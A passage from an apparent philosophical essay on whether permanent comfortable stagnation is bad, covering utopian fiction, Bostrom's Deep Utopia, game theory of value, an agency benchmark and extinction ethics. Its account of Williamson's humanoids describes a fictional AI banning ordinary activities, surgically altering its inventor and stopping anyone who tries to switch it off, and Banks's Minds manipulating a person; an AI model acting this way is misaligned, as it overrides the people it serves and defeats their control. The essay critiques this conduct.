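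On a desire theory that counts actual wants, these people do very well, because the state has shaped their wants to fit what it provides. They do very badly if we count only wants formed without manipulation, since recordings have repeated slogans to them in their sleep from early childhood.

A few of them can leave. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, sends misfits to islands, where they live among others too independent for ordinary society. Helmholtz Watson, who wants to write something better than propaganda, picks the Falklands because he thinks bad weather will help. Exile is a happy ending for him, but it removes the people who might have changed the society. If 1,000 people in each century would otherwise try to change the society's course and 900 of them accept a pleasant exile, its rate of exit from stagnation falls by roughly nine-tenths, even though nobody was forcibly stopped.

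Most readers find the world of Huxley's *Brave New World* horrible, but it is a poor test of whether comfort is horrible, because it also involves physical harm on an enormous scale. Technicians starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen to stunt them. Without the stunting, the castes and the recordings that condition children in their sleep, people would be healthy and have easy jobs, shallow amusements and a safe drug. That world is much closer to comfortable stagnation, and much less obviously horrible.

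### A rule against harm

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer free help. Their orders are "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They soon forbid a shopkeeper named Underhill to drive or shave himself, and forbid his wife to cook, because knives cut and stoves burn. The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the machinery that controls them and fails. They operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them. Underhill then assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left to do.

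The humanoids don't malfunction. Suppose that harm means injury and misery, and that losing the power to act doesn't count. Their behaviour then follows from the order to guard people from harm:

1. Nearly every activity carries some risk. An hour of carpentry might have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and an hour of watching a robot do carpentry a one in ten million chance.
2. Watching is safer, so the humanoids prefer it.
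3. What the carpenter loses by watching doesn't count, so a ban costs nothing. No risk is too small to justify one.
4. The same comparison rules out cooking, driving and swimming, one after another, until people are left with sitting down.
5. The carpenter is miserable, and misery is a harm. The humanoids can't give him back his chisels, so they have to change how he feels, with a drug or an operation.
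6. Anyone who tries to switch the humanoids off would expose everybody to injury, so they have to stop him.

Giving the carpenter's loss even a very small weight breaks this chain. Suppose a serious injury counts as 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from an hour of carpentry is then 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 units. If losing that hour counts as even 0.02 units of harm to the carpenter, the humanoids should leave him alone. The trouble comes from scoring his loss at exactly zero rather than from worrying too much about injuries.

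Giving agency absolute priority over safety causes different problems. If no amount of safety could justify taking a choice away from someone, the humanoids could not stop a drunk man from driving through a crowd. They would also have no way to settle conflicts between people's agency, because stopping the driver takes away his choice, but letting him go may kill a pedestrian, who would then lose every choice.

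Suppose instead that the humanoids treat agency as a quantity and try to preserve as much of it as possible. A climber of thirty who will live to eighty has about 292,000 waking hours ahead of her. If an hour on a particular cliff carries a one in 100,000 chance of death, she loses an expected 2.9 hours of future choosing by climbing it. Keeping her off the cliff takes away at most one hour. So the humanoids forbid the climb for the sake of her agency, and the result is the same as in Williamson's story. They might also force a contented, idle man to practise making decisions.

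It seems better to treat agency as a limit on what the manager may do. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that others may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to someone else. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back. Once he knows the danger, he may cross if he likes. Under this limit, the humanoids would stop the drunk driver, warn the climber and ignore the carpenter. The limit is harder to apply to children, and to adults whose wants somebody has manufactured. It also doesn't make people strive, so a society could respect it and still stagnate.

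### Machines that let people take risks

Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels, starting in 1987, about a civilisation called the Culture. Minds, AI systems far more intelligent than any human, run its ships and habitats. There is no money and almost no law. People live for about four hundred years, change sex if they feel like it, and release drugs from glands in their bodies.

The Minds are at least as powerful as Williamson's humanoids, but they let people get hurt. Most people keep a backup copy of their minds in case of accidents, but in *Look to Windward* (2000) some go rafting on lava without one. People can also leave the Culture. A faction that refused to fight in a war with another civilisation broke away and went on living in much the same way.

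No one needs the efforts of the Culture's people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a brilliant game player named Gurgeh is bored at home and cheers up only when he travels to a cruel empire where a game decides who rules. He finds a real purpose there, but the Minds have manipulated him into going because they want the empire to fall.

Gurgeh's story shows that "could they leave?" can be asked about individuals or about the whole society. People in the Culture can leave more easily than we can leave our own societies, but together they could probably never take control back from the Minds if the Minds objected. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. People's safety would depend on the Minds remaining as benevolent as Banks made them.

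### Nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. They live in a "solved world" where no practical task needs human effort, and they can redesign their own bodies and feelings.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom sees two problems here. The shallow one is that nobody has a job. Bostrom thinks people could deal with this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools teach children to enjoy sport, nature, conversation and the arts. The deep one is that even the things people do for their own benefit become pointless, because tiny robots could keep your muscles fit while you sleep and brain editing could give you a skill without study.

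Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, picks out Bostrom's example of parenting. If an AI nanny would raise a child better than the parents could, then every hour the parents spend caring for the child themselves does the child a little harm. Williamson's humanoids would therefore have to forbid parents from raising their own children.

In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. Without them, he wonders whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs". He thinks they need not, and his case rests on what he calls, according to The Independent, "five rings of defence":

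1. Pleasure. Bostrom admits that this is intellectually uninteresting, but says it might be the most important single thing. He suspects that people who sneer at it would change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology might offer.
2. Rich experience. People could take their pleasure in beauty, in understanding deep truths or in admiring goodness, perhaps with minds that are much better at all three.
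3. Activities done for their own sake. Someone might go for a walk or dance because she likes walking or dancing, whatever a machine could do instead.
4. Artificial purposes. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but only by means of a golf club, so no machine can achieve her goal for her.
5. Purposes that come from other people. If your friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, only you can do it. Many traditions are similar, since a robot that performed a family's rituals would not be continuing them.

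Bostrom adds that there may be many "quiet" values, such as honouring one's ancestors, that we hardly notice now because urgent needs take up our attention.

The first two rings would satisfy most hedonists. Objective-list theorists could also welcome the second and fifth, while perfectionists would look mainly to the third and fourth. The solved world is therefore far richer than a plateau where people lie around feeling content, although its technology has also stopped advancing. Bostrom says life in this world could be "like a living kaleidoscope", always the same at one level and endlessly varied at another, in a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He can therefore welcome a society that stops advancing because it has finished developing its technology, and still think it a catastrophe for a society to give up before then.

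### Can games supply achievement?

Bernard Suits gave the best-known argument that people would still have something worth doing in a world like Bostrom's. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, a player has a goal that can be understood without the game, follows rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, and accepts those rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would use one if he could.

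In Suits's utopia, computers grant every wish by telepathy. One man decides to build houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than ordering them. Suits concluded that everyone there would mainly play games, and that playing games is the highest good.

In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas agree that playing games is valuable but disagree about why. Hurka thinks good games are valuable because they are difficult. He gives each goal a person achieves one unit of value, plus one unit for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. If she instead reaches one main goal through two intermediate goals, each achieved through two smaller ones, the seven goals are worth 7 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17 units. Hurka also thinks that playing for the love of the challenge is a second good, because loving something good for what makes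 it good is itself good.

Hurka's model deals with the worry that perfectionists would have us wear ankle weights to work. The weights add very little value because they make the walk harder without adding new goals, whereas a chess match or an ocean crossing adds a great many goals.

Hurka doesn't think games can replace everything. Winning a major chess tournament is a lesser achievement than freeing a country from oppression, even if both are equally hard, because the second produces something good. People in Suits's utopia could perform every step of farming or medicine, but if a button can feed and cure everyone, they would not be feeding or curing anybody, and that good would be missing. Hurka still thinks such a world could be better on balance than any world where people's help is needed. In a later article, Hurka (2019) notes that pleasure, understanding and love are also good, so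 games don't have to be the only good in a life.

John Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. If he is right, a comfortable society loses less than Hurka would say, because people can enjoy playing cards for an afternoon without attempting anything difficult. *Games and the Good Life* criticises both men for defining play badly and taking too narrow a view of what games offer.

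Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, thinks Suits imagined something more ambitious than people repeating old jobs as hobbies. On his reading, some human abilities, such as skill at checkmate, only appear when a game calls for them, so a utopia would need games designed to bring out as many as possible. Yorke pictures a person as a row of a hundred switches, one for each ability, and says it is better to have eighty switched on than thirty. He admits we may not know enough about human abilities, or about game design, to do this well.

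Suits himself raised a doubt near the end of the book, where his Grasshopper has a vision of most people in utopia deciding that a life of games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. This worry seems realistic for the first generation, which would remember being useful. It's less clear that people who had never been needed would feel the same.

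### Three hundred years of being forty-two

Bernard Williams thought a life could go on too long. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973) he discussed a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir has kept the heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become cold and indifferent. She refuses another dose and dies.

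In Williams's terms, Elina has run out of categorical desires, the wants that give a person a reason to go on living. He argued that this would happen to anyone. If your character stays the same, you eventually use up everything that can interest you. If it keeps changing so that new things interest you, it is hard to see why you should now look forward to that distant person's life as your own.

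The first half of this argument depends on how quickly people's interests run out. Some pleasures wear out with repetition, but Bostrom doubts that all do. He suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. A person can also forget a novel and enjoy it again, or tire of painting and return to it fifty years later. So tedium seems to be a serious risk for some people, but not inevitable for everyone.

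According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler points out that Elina is only 342, so Williams's argument, if right, applies to very long lives as well as endless ones. Banks's people live a little longer than Elina, and then most of them choose to die.

Tedium is much less of a threat when people live for eighty years, even if the plateau they live on never ends. A child hearing her first violin doesn't care that ten generations heard one before her. Some boredom might even do such a society good, because bored people are more likely to try something new. People in a solved world could also edit their boredom away, but that would remove one of the few reasons they might have to change anything.

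### What reviewers doubt

Bostrom's main claim is that a solved world could make up in pleasure and beauty for what it lacks in purpose. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against one another, so we can't tell whether the compensation is enough. Suppose a good year today is worth 100 units, and 40 of them come from doing things that need doing. Without those 40, the other 60 would have to grow by two-thirds for a year in a solved world to be worth as much. That is easy if pleasure and beauty can become ten times as valuable, but it might be impossible if their value has an upper limit.

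Hammerton also finds a gap in Bostrom's treatment of meaning. Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on the subject, holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in a solved world could do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals.

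Alexander doubts whether some of the replacement purposes would survive. Weightlifting, for example, is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly what each person would lift after a year, the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. He also finds some of the purposes gimmicky, such as arranging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the climb will matter.

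Alexander prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly: setting aside zones where the machines don't help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind on the way down and begs for rescue, and whether the law should let people enter zones with no way to call for help. People would have to settle such questions through politics, which he thinks is another source of purpose. Whether a machine manager would allow these zones is also a good test of it, since the Minds probably would and Williamson's humanoids never could.

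Other reviewers question whether the inhabitants would be anything like us. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson writes that Bostrom imagines people with the values of present-day academics and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many past societies cared about. He also doubts that people like us would stay rich and in control for long. *Book review*, another response to *Deep Utopia*, criticises Bostrom for raising the danger of population growth, which could make everyone poor again, without resolving it. Davis expects that people in such a world would want to become something other than human.

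In a footnote that *Book review* quotes, Bostrom imagines aliens who want to preserve humanity's killers and despots as part of the earth's natural diversity, and who would hate to see "a monoculture of healthy, happy, well-fed people" replace them. Bostrom calls the aliens' attitude appallingly callous. One reader commented that such a monoculture does sound bad, though far from the worst outcome imaginable.

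We should be a little suspicious of reactions like this reader's. In the interview, Bostrom points out that any single improvement, such as ending childhood leukaemia, is obviously attractive, but a world with hundreds of improvements often isn't. He suggests that our goals depend on our present circumstances, so a very different life feels like somebody else's. A medieval peasant might have felt the same about our lives.

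| World | What people have | What is missing, and for whom it matters | Could they leave? | Who decides? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Safety, talk, lectures | Touch, first-hand knowledge, skill (objective-list theory, perfectionism) | Hardly, and fewer can as time passes | Nobody, in practice | Bad, and then fatal |
| *Brave New World* | Pleasure, health, easy work | Freely formed wants, family, art, science (every theory except simple hedonism and actual-desire theory) | A few misfits can | Ten Controllers | Bad, but mostly because of what the state does to people |
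| *With Folded Hands* | Complete safety | Almost any activity (every theory, until the humanoids alter people's feelings) | No | The humanoids | Very bad |
| The Culture | Health, long life, freedom, adventure | Being needed, collective control (some objective-list theories) | Yes, alone or in groups | Individuals in their own lives, the Minds in most large matters | Good, if the Minds stay benevolent |
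| Bostrom's solved world | Intense pleasure, beauty, chosen challenges | Useful achievement (objective-list theory, Metz's theory of meaning) | Bostrom leaves this open | Bostrom leaves this open | Probably good, if people can refuse help and take risks |

All five worlds are comfortable, so comfort can't explain why some are much worse than others. The two best ones leave people room to attempt difficult things. Among the three described as functioning societies with someone in charge, the worlds are also better when the managers let people decide more for themselves.

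### Serving wants and supporting agency

A manager can give people what they ask for and still leave them helpless. A ghostwriter who writes every letter you request gives you what you want, but an editor who shows you what is wrong with your draft also helps you write the next one. The humanoids fail because they override people, but an obedient machine could also make a society passive if people kept asking it to do everything. We can't tell from users' satisfaction whether a machine is leaving them helpless, since Sharma and colleagues found that people rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average.

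In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference in AI assistants. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by acting in one's environment, and they chose six kinds of assistant behaviour that should support it. For each kind, an AI model wrote 3,000 imaginary user messages. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and then selected 500 varied ones. A second model scored each assistant's replies out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The table gives the average scores of 25 assistants.

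| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information before answering | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without waiting for a request | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
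| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's assistants supported agency most overall, but they did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent. They averaged 59.5 per cent on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's assistants. A typical reply hesitated and then recommended a decision anyway.

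Newer assistants weren't consistently better at supporting agency. The latest ones in the study asked many more clarifying questions than most older ones, but Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 12.7 per cent. All of these assistants date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the ones people use now. They suggest, though, that making an assistant more capable doesn't automatically make it better at supporting agency.

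Two of the six behaviours, deferring decisions and keeping social boundaries, require an assistant to resist what the user asks for, which raises a mild form of Williamson's problem again. A tired woman who has thought hard about two jobs may sincerely want a machine to pick one, and an assistant that refuses overrides her choice to protect her power to choose. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such cases and warn against treating the scores as targets. They also note that supporting a user's agency can do serious harm if the user wants to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. Mill would set the limit there too.

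The marking is only moderately reliable. When 468 people judged 900 of the replies, the agreement between the AI marker's scores and their average score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between individual people and the average of the others was lower, at 0.32. People clearly differ about what supporting agency means, so it's hard to say what a correct score would be.

A more basic limit is that each test consists of one imaginary message and one reply, whereas Vashti became helpless over many exchanges. An assistant could behave well in every test and still do a little more for its users each month. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest testing the effects directly with randomised trials in education, like the Turkish trial of chatbots that gave pupils either answers or hints.

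## Is permanent comfort worse than mass death or extinction?

Even Vashti's tunnels, before the Machine broke down, may have been better than a world with nobody in it. Derek Parfit devised a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that helps us judge how much better, and Bostrom quotes it at length. Parfit compares a world that stays at peace with two possible nuclear wars, one that leaves only 1 per cent of humanity alive and one that leaves no survivors.

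Nearly everyone would rank peace as better than a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and that war as better than extinction. Parfit asks whether the first difference or the second is greater, and he expected most people to choose the first. With eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would add only 80 million deaths.

Parfit thought the gap between extinction and a war that kills 99 per cent of people was much greater than the gap between that war and peace. The earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and the war's survivors could have descendants throughout that time. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have lasted less than a second.

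We can add the 300-year plateau and the endless plateau to Parfit's list. Neither kills anyone, but the 300-year plateau delays everything that would come afterwards, and the endless one prevents it. If extinction is so bad mainly because it destroys the future, then endless comfort might be worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people and leaves the rest to rebuild. But if the main reason is that people die, endless comfort is much closer to peace.

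### Which gap do people think is bigger?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of Parfit's question, replacing the war that kills 99 per cent of people with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent. The results supported Parfit's guess. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent thought the difference between the catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the catastrophe.

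The researchers gave other groups different versions of the story. When people were reminded that survivors could go on to have a long future, 50 per cent thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was bigger. When they were also told that this future would be extremely good, 77 per cent did. The figures were lower in an American sample, at 19 per cent for the original story, 39 per cent with the reminder of a long future and 67 per cent when that future was extremely good.

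Schubert and colleagues described a good future with no war, crime, depression or sadness, in which people were much happier than they are today. They didn't ask about plateaus, but a comfortable one could offer nearly all of that. The description also promised a future better "in every conceivable way", so some participants may have imagined great discoveries too. Still, we can't assume that people who want to save the future for the sake of a utopia would be disappointed with permanent comfort.

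### The size of the future

Bostrom bases his claim that permanent stagnation is comparable to extinction on how much the future could hold. He starts by estimating how many people could live. If the earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length, which is more than a million times the number alive now.

He then assumes that two similar good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they already exist. These assumptions fit the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being, including that of people not yet born. On these assumptions, reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

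This is a powerful argument against extinction, but a much weaker one for thinking that stagnation is comparably bad. A billion people could live comfortably on Earth for a billion years without inventing anything, as long as nothing killed them first. All 10¹⁶ lives would still be lived. The loss would have to be either the extra quality those lives could have had or the lives that people could have had elsewhere.

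Bostrom thinks mature technology could give people much longer and more fulfilling lives, and let them settle other star systems. One of his lower estimates is that the accessible universe could support 10³⁴ years of human life, compared with about 10¹⁸ on an earthbound plateau. If every good year counts equally, the plateau achieves one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible. On that scale it would be almost indistinguishable from extinction, even if its people were ten times happier.

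The same reasoning explains why Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief". Nobody can settle space faster than light, so a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually have. Three comfortable centuries at the beginning would make almost no difference. Bostrom also suggests that people would probably rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of civilisation. If they did, Parfit's 99 per cent war would be another delay in the long run, though an appalling one.

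All this assumes that a society that keeps developing will survive. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, considers a constant extinction risk of *r* per century. If each century is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 per cent, but only four at 20 per cent.

A plateau could then be the better choice. Suppose a century on the plateau is worth half as much as a century of development but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, because nobody is inventing new weapons. The plateau is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 centuries of development, about twelve times as much as a developing future with a 20 per cent risk. Even if the second century of development were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the developing future would be worth only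 20 on the same scale.

Development is by far the better choice if the danger passes. If the risk is 20 per cent in each of the first two centuries and 0.1 per cent in each century after that, development is worth about 641 centuries. People who expect the danger to pass call the present a "time of perils". *High risk, low reward* argues that this hypothesis lacks good support. The case for treating permanent comfort as a catastrophe therefore depends on an empirical claim about future safety as well as on a theory of value.

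### A scale from 0 to 100

Suppose that extinction scores 0, permanent comfort scores 5, and the best future people could achieve scores 100. Suppose also that a disaster kills most people and leaves the survivors with a chance *q* of full recovery. If they recover, the long-run future scores 100, since a few lost centuries hardly affect it. If they don't, we can count it as 0. The disaster's expected score is therefore 100*q*, which is higher than the score for permanent comfort if *q* is more than 5 per cent.

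On these numbers, a war that killed billions and left a one in ten chance of recovery would be better in the long run than a world in which everyone is safe for ever. That is hard to accept, and it depends entirely on the low score for comfort. If permanent comfort scored 60, the war would be better only if the chance of recovery were above 60 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out the people who die. On the total view, this hardly matters, because eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of 10¹⁶ lives. But many people think we owe more to those who are alive than to those who might be born. We can represent this by giving each future a second score for how well it goes for the people alive at the start. Permanent comfort scores 90, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of them scores 1, and extinction scores 0.

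Let *k* be the weight on the living and 1 − *k* the weight on the long run. If the chance of recovery is 90 per cent, comfort scores 5(1 − *k*) + 90*k* overall and the disaster scores 90(1 − *k*) + *k*. Comfort scores higher if *k* is above about 49 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other long-run values of comfort.

| Long-run score of permanent comfort | Counting only the long run, the disaster scores higher if the chance of recovery is above | With a 90% chance of recovery, comfort scores higher if the weight on the living is above |
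|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 49% |
| 20 | 20% | 44% |
| 60 | 60% | 25% |
| 90 | 90% | 0% |

Extinction ranks last in every row. Whether permanent comfort or mass death ranks higher depends on how good permanent comfort is, how likely recovery is, and how much the deaths of living people count, and nobody knows the right value for any of these.

A higher score also doesn't make an action right. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that you can hope for an outcome and still think it would be wrong to choose it, for example because it is wrong to take large risks with other people's lives. A government that started a nuclear war to rescue its people from idleness would be acting monstrously, even if the long-run outcome scored higher. It could try peaceful remedies instead, such as opening a university.

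More realistic choices involve smaller sacrifices. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines that terrorists can build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also make the world less diverse and more authoritarian, and so 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

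By this reckoning, a slight but permanent loss of vitality can be worse than a small chance of extinction. People alive at the time might reasonably disagree, since a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. They could also deny that a government's effects would last for ever. If the loss lasted only for the first 300 years of a million-year future, it would remove about 0.0015 per cent of the future's value, and the world government would clearly be the better choice.

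### What would a score of 5 mean?

MacAskill and Moorhouse score futures by comparing them with gambles that risk extinction. A score of 5 out of 100 for permanent comfort means that having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 95 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the gamble is worse must give comfort a higher score.

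They apply this to a world they call common-sense utopia. About a hundred billion people live there at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. War is over, animals hardly suffer, and nature has recovered. Science and technology keep advancing, so this world isn't a plateau, but it has everything that makes one attractive.

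*Beyond Existential Risk* reports a common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify trading this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Most people would probably agree. But refusing that gamble implies only that common-sense utopia scores more than 0.1 out of 100. To score more than 50, it would have to be better than a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best feasible future.

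How bad permanent comfort would be depends largely on how value grows with scale. On a linear view, twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. People could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On a bounded view, the value of a future has an upper limit, and a happy world around one star might get close to it.

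In an illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia a score of 0.01 out of 100 on a linear view and 80 on each of two bounded views. Someone who finds the three views equally likely would get an average of about 53, assuming the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most plausible ways of comparing the views give the linear one more influence.

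They also argue that most bounded views are harder to satisfy than they look. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's share is so small that doubling it would almost double the value humanity adds, so the view is linear in practice. If good and bad things count separately, and one happy solar system takes us halfway to the limit on good, then one equally miserable solar system takes us halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation of 10²² stars could then lose half of its possible value to suffering around a single star.

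That last result makes the separate counting seem doubtful. Most people would think that one miserable solar system among 10²² is a tragedy for those who live there, but not that it destroys half of all value. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is far from obvious. If we trust our intuitions about gambles, even a comfortable plateau could score well above 5, though it should score lower than common-sense utopia unless pleasure is all that matters.

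### Multiplying the good things

Another reason MacAskill and Moorhouse expect low scores is that a single flaw might spoil an otherwise excellent future. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is 1/2, but the average value of the future is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the best one in a thousand score 0.48 or more.

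A comfortable plateau seems to be such a future. We might give it 0.95 for safety, 0.9 for happiness, 0.9 for freedom, 0.8 for friendship and 0.05 for achievement. The average of these scores is 0.72, but their product is only about 0.03. So the plateau is a good future if we average the scores, but has lost nearly all its value if we multiply them.

Multiplying makes sense when each thing is useless without the others, like an aeroplane's wings and engine. The good things in a life don't seem to be like that. A healthy, happy woman with close friends and no achievements may be missing something important, but few people would say she has only 3 per cent of a good life. The model also implies, strangely, that a delightful world with no achievement would be worth exactly as much as extinction.

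The average score also depends on how we divide up the factors. If we split achievement into science and art and score them independently, there are six factors, and the average falls from 1/32 to 1/64 of the maximum even though nothing in the world has changed. The model is a useful reminder that a future can go well in most respects and still be far from the best one, but it can't measure how far.

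A future can also be far from the best possible and still be very good. A person who owned one billionth of the world's wealth would have several hundred thousand dollars. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that some low-scoring futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. A plateau worth 3 out of 100 could last a billion years and contain far more happiness than all of history so far.

A future's score can even fall because we learn that more was possible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery cut the score of every earthbound future by the same factor. It didn't make anyone's life worse or give anyone a reason to be less glad that humanity would survive.

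The missed possibilities still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might redesign their own preferences and become highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Their satisfaction would be real, but they would be poor judges of how much better life could have been.

### Only those who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child, nobody feels sorry for the child who is never born, because there is no such child. The same seems true of the 10¹⁶ people who might have lived. If it is, their absence is no reason to prefer a terrible war to comfortable stagnation.

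Extinction is still dreadful on this view, because it kills everyone alive. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent millions or billions of people from existing. By that standard, killing 99 per cent of people is almost as bad as killing everyone. An endless plateau is about as good as a 300-year one, since nobody alive at the start will live to see the difference, and the people born later would not have existed if history had gone differently.

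Person-affecting views have more trouble explaining why it would be bad if everyone painlessly stopped having children. The last generation might be lonely and short of carers, but machines could look after them. Schubert and colleagues tested a version of this case, in which the catastrophe leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them. In Britain, the share who thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was bigger rose from 23 to 47 per cent. The rise in America was smaller and could have been due to chance. At least some people seem to care about missing generations when deaths don't draw their attention away.

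Caring only about people who exist doesn't always favour safety either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk those now alive should accept to develop AI far more capable than people. He supposes that they can otherwise expect to live another 40 years on average. If the AI worked well, it might cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. Taking the risk *x* of immediate death for everyone then increases their life expectancy as long as

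(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to about 33 per cent. So a person-affecting view could condemn a permanent plateau after all, if staying on it meant that everyone alive would grow old and die when they needn't have.

The figure of 97 per cent should make us wary of the calculation. The same calculation would also justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, which is more than 40. Most people would reject that plan at once. Average years of life don't reflect how the years are shared or whether anyone agreed to the risk. In this paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves those of future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*,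 a defender of the analysis calls this perspective one possible part of a more plausible view, not the correct view on its own.

### Preventing suffering first

People who put the prevention of suffering first have a strong case for permanent comfort. They think relieving agony is urgent, but see no need to create people just so they can enjoy life. A civilisation that spread across the galaxy might create vast suffering along with its achievements, perhaps among animals or conscious machines. A comfortable, stagnant civilisation would have little suffering and would not spread it.

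MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view on which the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. On those figures, a one in 10,000 chance of the worst future cancels out an almost certain chance of the best. Someone who held this view might well prefer a reliably pleasant plateau to any attempt at something greater.

If only suffering matters, a painless end to humanity is better than comfortable stagnation in which people are occasionally injured. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to the view in 1958, when he imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly and would apparently have a duty to do it. A defender of the view can answer that killing people violates their rights, or that suffering matters most but is not all that matters. Either answer can make stagnation preferable to extinction.

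Few people seem to accept the extreme view that permanent comfort is worse than extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66 to 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they tended to think both were bad. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad, which suggests that many would also see something to regret in permanent stagnation.

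### Unfinished projects and the stationary state

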